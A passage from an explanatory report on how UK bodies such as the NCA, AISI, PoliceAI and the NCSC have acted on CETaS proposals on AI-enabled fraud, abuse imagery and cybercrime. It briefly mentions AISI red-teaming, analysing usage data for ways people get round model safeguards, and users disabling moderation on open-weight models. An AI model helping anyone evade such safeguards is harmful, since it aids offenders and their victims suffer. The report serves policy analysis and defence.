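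Criminals' choice of tools also limits the problem for now. The forum researchers found that most of those adopting AI used mainstream, legitimate products instead of tools made for crime, and that safeguards were having a real effect. Better safeguards would push some offenders towards open-weight models and leave others with nothing they could easily use. The database could show which was happening, and police could use its records to train officers and warn banks even when no developer can act.

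### The case for legislation

The CETaS team thought that new laws might deter criminals in the long term, but that police needed a more direct approach in the meantime, built around their own use of AI. This makes sense for fraud, because the Fraud Act 2006 already covers dishonest false representations made by any method, including a cloned voice, as well as making or supplying articles for use in fraud. Police mostly lack evidence and access to suspects, many of whom are abroad, and a new offence would provide neither.

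The argument is weaker for child sexual abuse material. Lawal and Jones describe UK law as fairly robust against synthetic images but not designed with generative AI in mind. They point to the Crime and Policing Bill, which created provisions against AI models optimised to produce such material. Such a law lets police act against someone who has the model without tracing every image made with it, and could help as soon as it is in force.

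Legislation could also put duties on developers before they release a model, which matters most for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them after release. Participants in the March 2025 workshop agreed that neither self-regulation nor a ban on open-source development would be enough. They preferred to combine filtering the training data, restricting harmful prompts and moderating what the model produces. Someone running an open-weight model at home can switch off the prompt restrictions and moderation, but cannot easily restore what the developer left out of the training data. The proposed taskforce could encourage developers to filter that data, but Parliament would have to legislate to make it compulsory.

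## What have UK security bodies done about these proposals?

No UK body has published a point-by-point reply to the CETaS recommendations, so the alternative is to compare what CETaS recommended with what exists now. Some of the ideas were already government policy when CETaS published them, so the comparison has to take dates into account.

### The policy the reports entered

In October 2023, the UK government published a forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Its central judgement was that generative AI would mostly amplify existing risks, while sharply increasing the speed and scale of some. The first CETaS report reached much the same view that December, so their agreement can't show that CETaS influenced the government.

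The forecast used a probability yardstick in which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. The government thought it highly likely that AI would help criminals to carry out more frequent and sophisticated fraud, impersonation and ransomware attacks, and to make more child sexual abuse images. It thought it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. It thought AI could help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and attack planning, but was almost certain that the need for physical supplies would still impede sophisticated physical attacks.

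The UK government also judged that governments were highly likely to lack full insight into what AI companies were doing, and that it would be hard to track which threat actors had adopted the technology. CETaS was therefore proposing solutions to a problem the government had already described.

AISI began work the following month. It turned towards security in February 2025, when the government renamed it and gave it a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named fraud and child sexual abuse among the team's concerns. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", so it is hard to tell how far its direction changed along with its name.

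The announcement came just over six weeks before CETaS recommended that AISI make fraud an immediate priority. The CETaS team had consulted people in government for its report, so either group could have influenced the other.

### Monitoring

CETaS's main proposals for monitoring were the AI Crime Taskforce and its central database. The NCA told The Stack in April 2025 that it welcomed the attention and would closely examine the recommendations. It also pointed to an existing strategy on criminal use of AI, overseen by Alex Murray, an NCA director and the first national policing lead for AI.

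That promise commits the National Crime Agency to very little. A research centre has no power to demand the kind of reply the agency gave the police inspectorate. In *NCA response to HMICFRS effectiveness and efficiency report*, the agency lists 12 recommendations or areas for improvement and accepts the intent of all of them.

As of December 2026, there is no known public record of a decision on the taskforce, the database or the proposed Europol working group. The NCA could have rejected the ideas, or adopted parts of them without announcing it. The status of the Europol group is the least certain, because Europol could have started similar work without any UK body publicising it.

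The body most like the proposed taskforce is the Policing AI Threat Hub, part of PoliceAI, a national centre that the government launched on 10 June 2026. According to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the hub will lead the national policing response to AI-enabled crime. Like the proposed taskforce, it has Home Office funding and a coordinating role, but the College of Policing, which sets standards and training for officers, hosts it instead of the NCA. The centre serves the 43 forces of England and Wales, whereas the taskforce was to collect data from across the UK. PoliceAI has about 50 staff, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), which does not give a number for the hub.

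Murray, who oversaw the strategy that the NCA cited in its reply to CETaS, is now interim director of PoliceAI, the body that resembles the taskforce. He may well have drawn on the report, but neither launch announcement mentions CETaS, and police facing a new kind of crime could easily have decided on a national unit without its advice.

The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists "better recording of AI-enabled crime" among the hub's tasks. This is the closest public match to the logging proposal, but it is still a plan and does not mention a central database or recording which tool an offender used.

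Figures for fraud show how badly the police need better records. The website Parallel Parliament republishes questions to ministers, and in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) the minister Dan Jarvis said that the government had no estimate of the full cost of AI-enabled fraud. He gave losses from reports to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, in which AI was a suspected factor:

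| Period | Reported losses |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | £0.69 million |
| 2024 | £4.55 million |
| January to September 2025 | £3.74 million |

At the same rate, losses for the whole of 2025 would have been about £5 million, only a tenth more than in 2024. Yet the City of London Police figures rose eightfold between the financial years 2024–25 and 2025–26. The periods differ, and the two counts may define AI involvement differently, but someone's view of how fast the problem is growing would still depend on which set they used. In a related point about PoliceAI, RUSI argues that the Home Office should redesign its crime-recording guidance with later analysis in mind and that officers need to understand why good records matter.

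The recommendation for regular intelligence assessments has fared better, though such assessments were partly in place already. The National Crime Agency's *SOC Online*, the part of its 2026 threat assessment on serious and organised crime online, has a section on AI. It describes fake documents that get past identity checks, translation tools that help criminals target victims in other languages, and automated emails tailored to evade spam filters. Its most precise figures on AI come from a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, which found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe class in UK law.

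The assessment mostly describes types of tool without naming products. An exception is the case of a man in South London who groomed children worldwide while posing as a teenage boy. Investigators found 204 Google Translate entries in which he had translated sexual instructions into Russian and Polish. The police could therefore establish which tool he had used and for what, and a database would need thousands of entries with this information.

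According to TechRound, ACE, a Home Office technology unit, also sends more than 350 people in law enforcement a monthly newsletter on new AI tools and how criminals might use them. The 2025 proposal, by contrast, was mainly about collecting information from the police.

### Information for testers and developers

The 2024 and 2025 reports recommended model tests informed by intelligence about real offenders. AISI's current work comes closer to what the reports recommended than any work on monitoring does.

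The AI Security Institute begins with risk modelling. Staff identify the stages of a crime at which AI could help most, including by letting offenders attempt it on many more targets. They then test models in several ways:

- They measure how much models help with criminal tasks, and are extending these tests to audio, images and video.
- They plan to examine consumer apps built on the models, such as tools for editing or generating content.
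- They analyse anonymised usage data for signs of misuse and for ways that people get around safeguards.
- They run red-teaming exercises, in which specialists play the part of criminals and judge how useful the answers are.

The best evidence that AISI does this work is the completed, public fraud study by Mai and colleagues. Evidence for the other tests is weaker and comes from an AISI recruitment post. That post was also advertising for someone to lead the criminal misuse work, so some of what it describes was probably still at an early stage.

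The usage data also differs from the police records CETaS had in mind. AISI calls it "open-source", which probably means collections of chatbot conversations that researchers have made public. Such data can reveal attempts that never led to a crime and that no victim would report. It is less likely to include professional criminals, who have good reason to keep their conversations private, and it can't show whether an attempt worked. Police records are stronger on those last two points, so AISI would ideally use both sources.

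AISI has some access to police knowledge. It works with national security partners and serious crime experts in government, and says their insights directly inform its approach. According to Parallel Parliament, Jarvis told Parliament in June 2025 that the Home Office was working with AISI on its evaluations. An experienced fraud investigator may help a tester more than a spreadsheet of cases. But this is not a systematic flow of intelligence, and there is no public example of an NCA finding that led to a particular test.

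AISI also says its research will identify whether "inflection points" have been reached. The 2024 briefing used the same term, but this is little evidence that it influenced AISI, because the phrase is common in technology forecasting and AISI neither cites the briefing nor adopts its list. AISI's account also gives no thresholds for criminal misuse, so it doesn't fix the briefing's main weakness.

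The National Crime Agency (NCA) works with technology companies mainly on fraud. From 6 to 9 October 2026, it hosted more than 100 people from law enforcement and industry in London, including representatives of Meta, Microsoft and Google, for an operation against crime groups across Africa. According to the NCA's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud*, the operation led to almost 30 arrests, mostly in Ghana and Nigeria, and the removal of 3.7 million online profiles and accounts.

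This was the fourth such operation and the first that the NCA had hosted. It shows that the agency can get companies to act quickly on police information and can work with countries that a Europol group would not have covered. But the NCA's announcement does not describe anyone telling AI developers how scammers got models to help them, which is a different task from removing scammers' accounts.

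The National Crime Agency's *NECC annual report 2025-2026*, from its National Economic Crime Centre, covers a pilot of an Online Crime Centre with the Home Office and City of London Police. The centre is intended to let public bodies share data with private firms, and currently deals with online crime in general. If AI developers joined, it could become a more permanent channel for the warnings in the 2025 proposals, which did not specify how to send them.

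### Capacity

Most of the new investment is in AI that saves police time. PoliceAI has £75 million over three years, and ministers expect it to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. In one trial, software processed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. Up to ten forces will pilot tools that help officers sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence before a national rollout in 2027.

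The 2025 report recommended that police adopt AI faster, so this is progress towards that recommendation. But using AI doesn't necessarily equip police to investigate AI-enabled crime. A detective whose software summarises a case file in minutes still may not recognise a cloned voice. Officers could use the time saved to learn such skills, or they could spend it on neighbourhood patrols, where ministers have said they want more officers.

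An MP asked how the National Crime Agency (NCA) had used AI over the previous year. The answer, given in February 2025, listed automated case management and back-office work in human resources and finance as examples (Parallel Parliament, *National Crime Agency*, 2025).

The two kinds of capacity overlap most in work on deepfakes. The Threat Hub will supply forces with detection tools and training, and will try to protect the courts from AI-generated false evidence. The Home Office has set up a framework for testing how well detection tools work, and the UK government names the Alan Turing Institute among the partners. This links the institute to the Home Office, but CETaS is one centre within a large institute, and the link doesn't show that any of the three reports prompted the project. The same caution applies to Sippy's 2024 survey, which found public support for police training on sexual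 deepfakes.

In 2023 CETaS asked the Home Office to clarify the legal status of models trained on child sexual abuse material. Ministers announced in February 2025 that they would outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised to make such images, and by June 2026 the government had introduced legislation to ban the tools. This is probably the clearest case of the government doing what one of the reports asked, although no public source credits CETaS. Since May 2026 it has also been illegal to create, adapt or supply a tool for making intimate images of people without their consent.

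The NCA probably could not have run the taskforce well without more money and better technology. HMICFRS inspectors concluded in *National Crime Agency inspection effectiveness and efficiency* that the agency lacked the resources to meet all the demands on it. They also thought that regional units and local forces probably could not take on the excess. Their most serious criticism was of the agency's IT, which they told it to improve urgently.

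An earlier inspection looked at the National Crime Agency's data analysis unit, which would be well placed to run a database of criminal AI use. In one three-month period, the unit's searches found more than 2,100 potential links to serious and organised crime. But in its *NCA Director General Response Statement to HMICFRS National Data Exploitation Capability report*, the agency acknowledges that it struggles to compete with private employers for specialists. It also accepted that it needed a plan to move information automatically between the three tiers of government security classification, which matters because a finding held on a secret system can't easily reach a developer or a bank.

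The UK government announced in January 2026 that a new National Police Service would take in the NCA's capabilities, along with Counter Terrorism Policing and the regional organised crime units. PoliceAI will also join. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* adds that overall responsibility for fraud, economic crime and cybercrime will move to the new service. This could put the Threat Hub and the NCA's cybercrime investigators in one organisation, which would remove much of the difference between the hub and the proposed taskforce. The coming merger also gives the NCA a reason not to build a new unit now.

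### How the 2023 forecasts compare with 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, provides most of the public evidence from the intelligence agencies. MI5 and MI6 publish little about their methods, so their silence does not show whether they took CETaS's advice.

The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne is concerned that AI can find old weaknesses in software very quickly. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed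 more than a thousand weaknesses in a single month.

| Forecast to 2025, made in October 2023 | Later evidence | How it held up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly likely to make fraud, impersonation and abuse imagery more frequent and sophisticated | The National Crime Agency describes AI in use for fraud, false documents and abuse imagery | Well |
| Criminals "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware | The National Crime Agency reports "incremental improvements" in AI-generated malware | Fairly well for its period |
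| Unlikely to fully automate hacking | The NCSC describes a "major step change" in offensive capability by December 2026 | Probably right for 2025, but no longer a safe guide |
| Physical supplies almost certain to impede sophisticated terrorist attacks | Hall and CTC Sentinel found limited change in terrorism | Well, on thin evidence |
| Monitoring of adoption by threat actors will be hard | Ministers still had no full estimate of AI-enabled fraud in December 2025 | Well |

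The forecast about malware is the hardest to score because "less likely" isn't a term on the government's own yardstick and has no stated comparison. The forecast about automated hacking is much easier to score because it has a probability and an end date.

The NCA and the NCSC describe different things in the table, which is why they seem to disagree about malware. The NCA was reporting on malware it had seen. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the source of the phrase "major step change", is about what the newest models can do. According to Martin, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. The 2024 briefing's material on how ready malicious actors are to adopt AI is most useful when, as now, capability has moved ahead of recorded crime.

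The NCSC does not expect the gap to last. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, quotes Horne's complaint that Britain has "got away with tech on the cheap" for decades. The centre wants organisations to invest urgently in resilience, which, unlike the CETaS plan, doesn't depend on knowing which tools criminals use.
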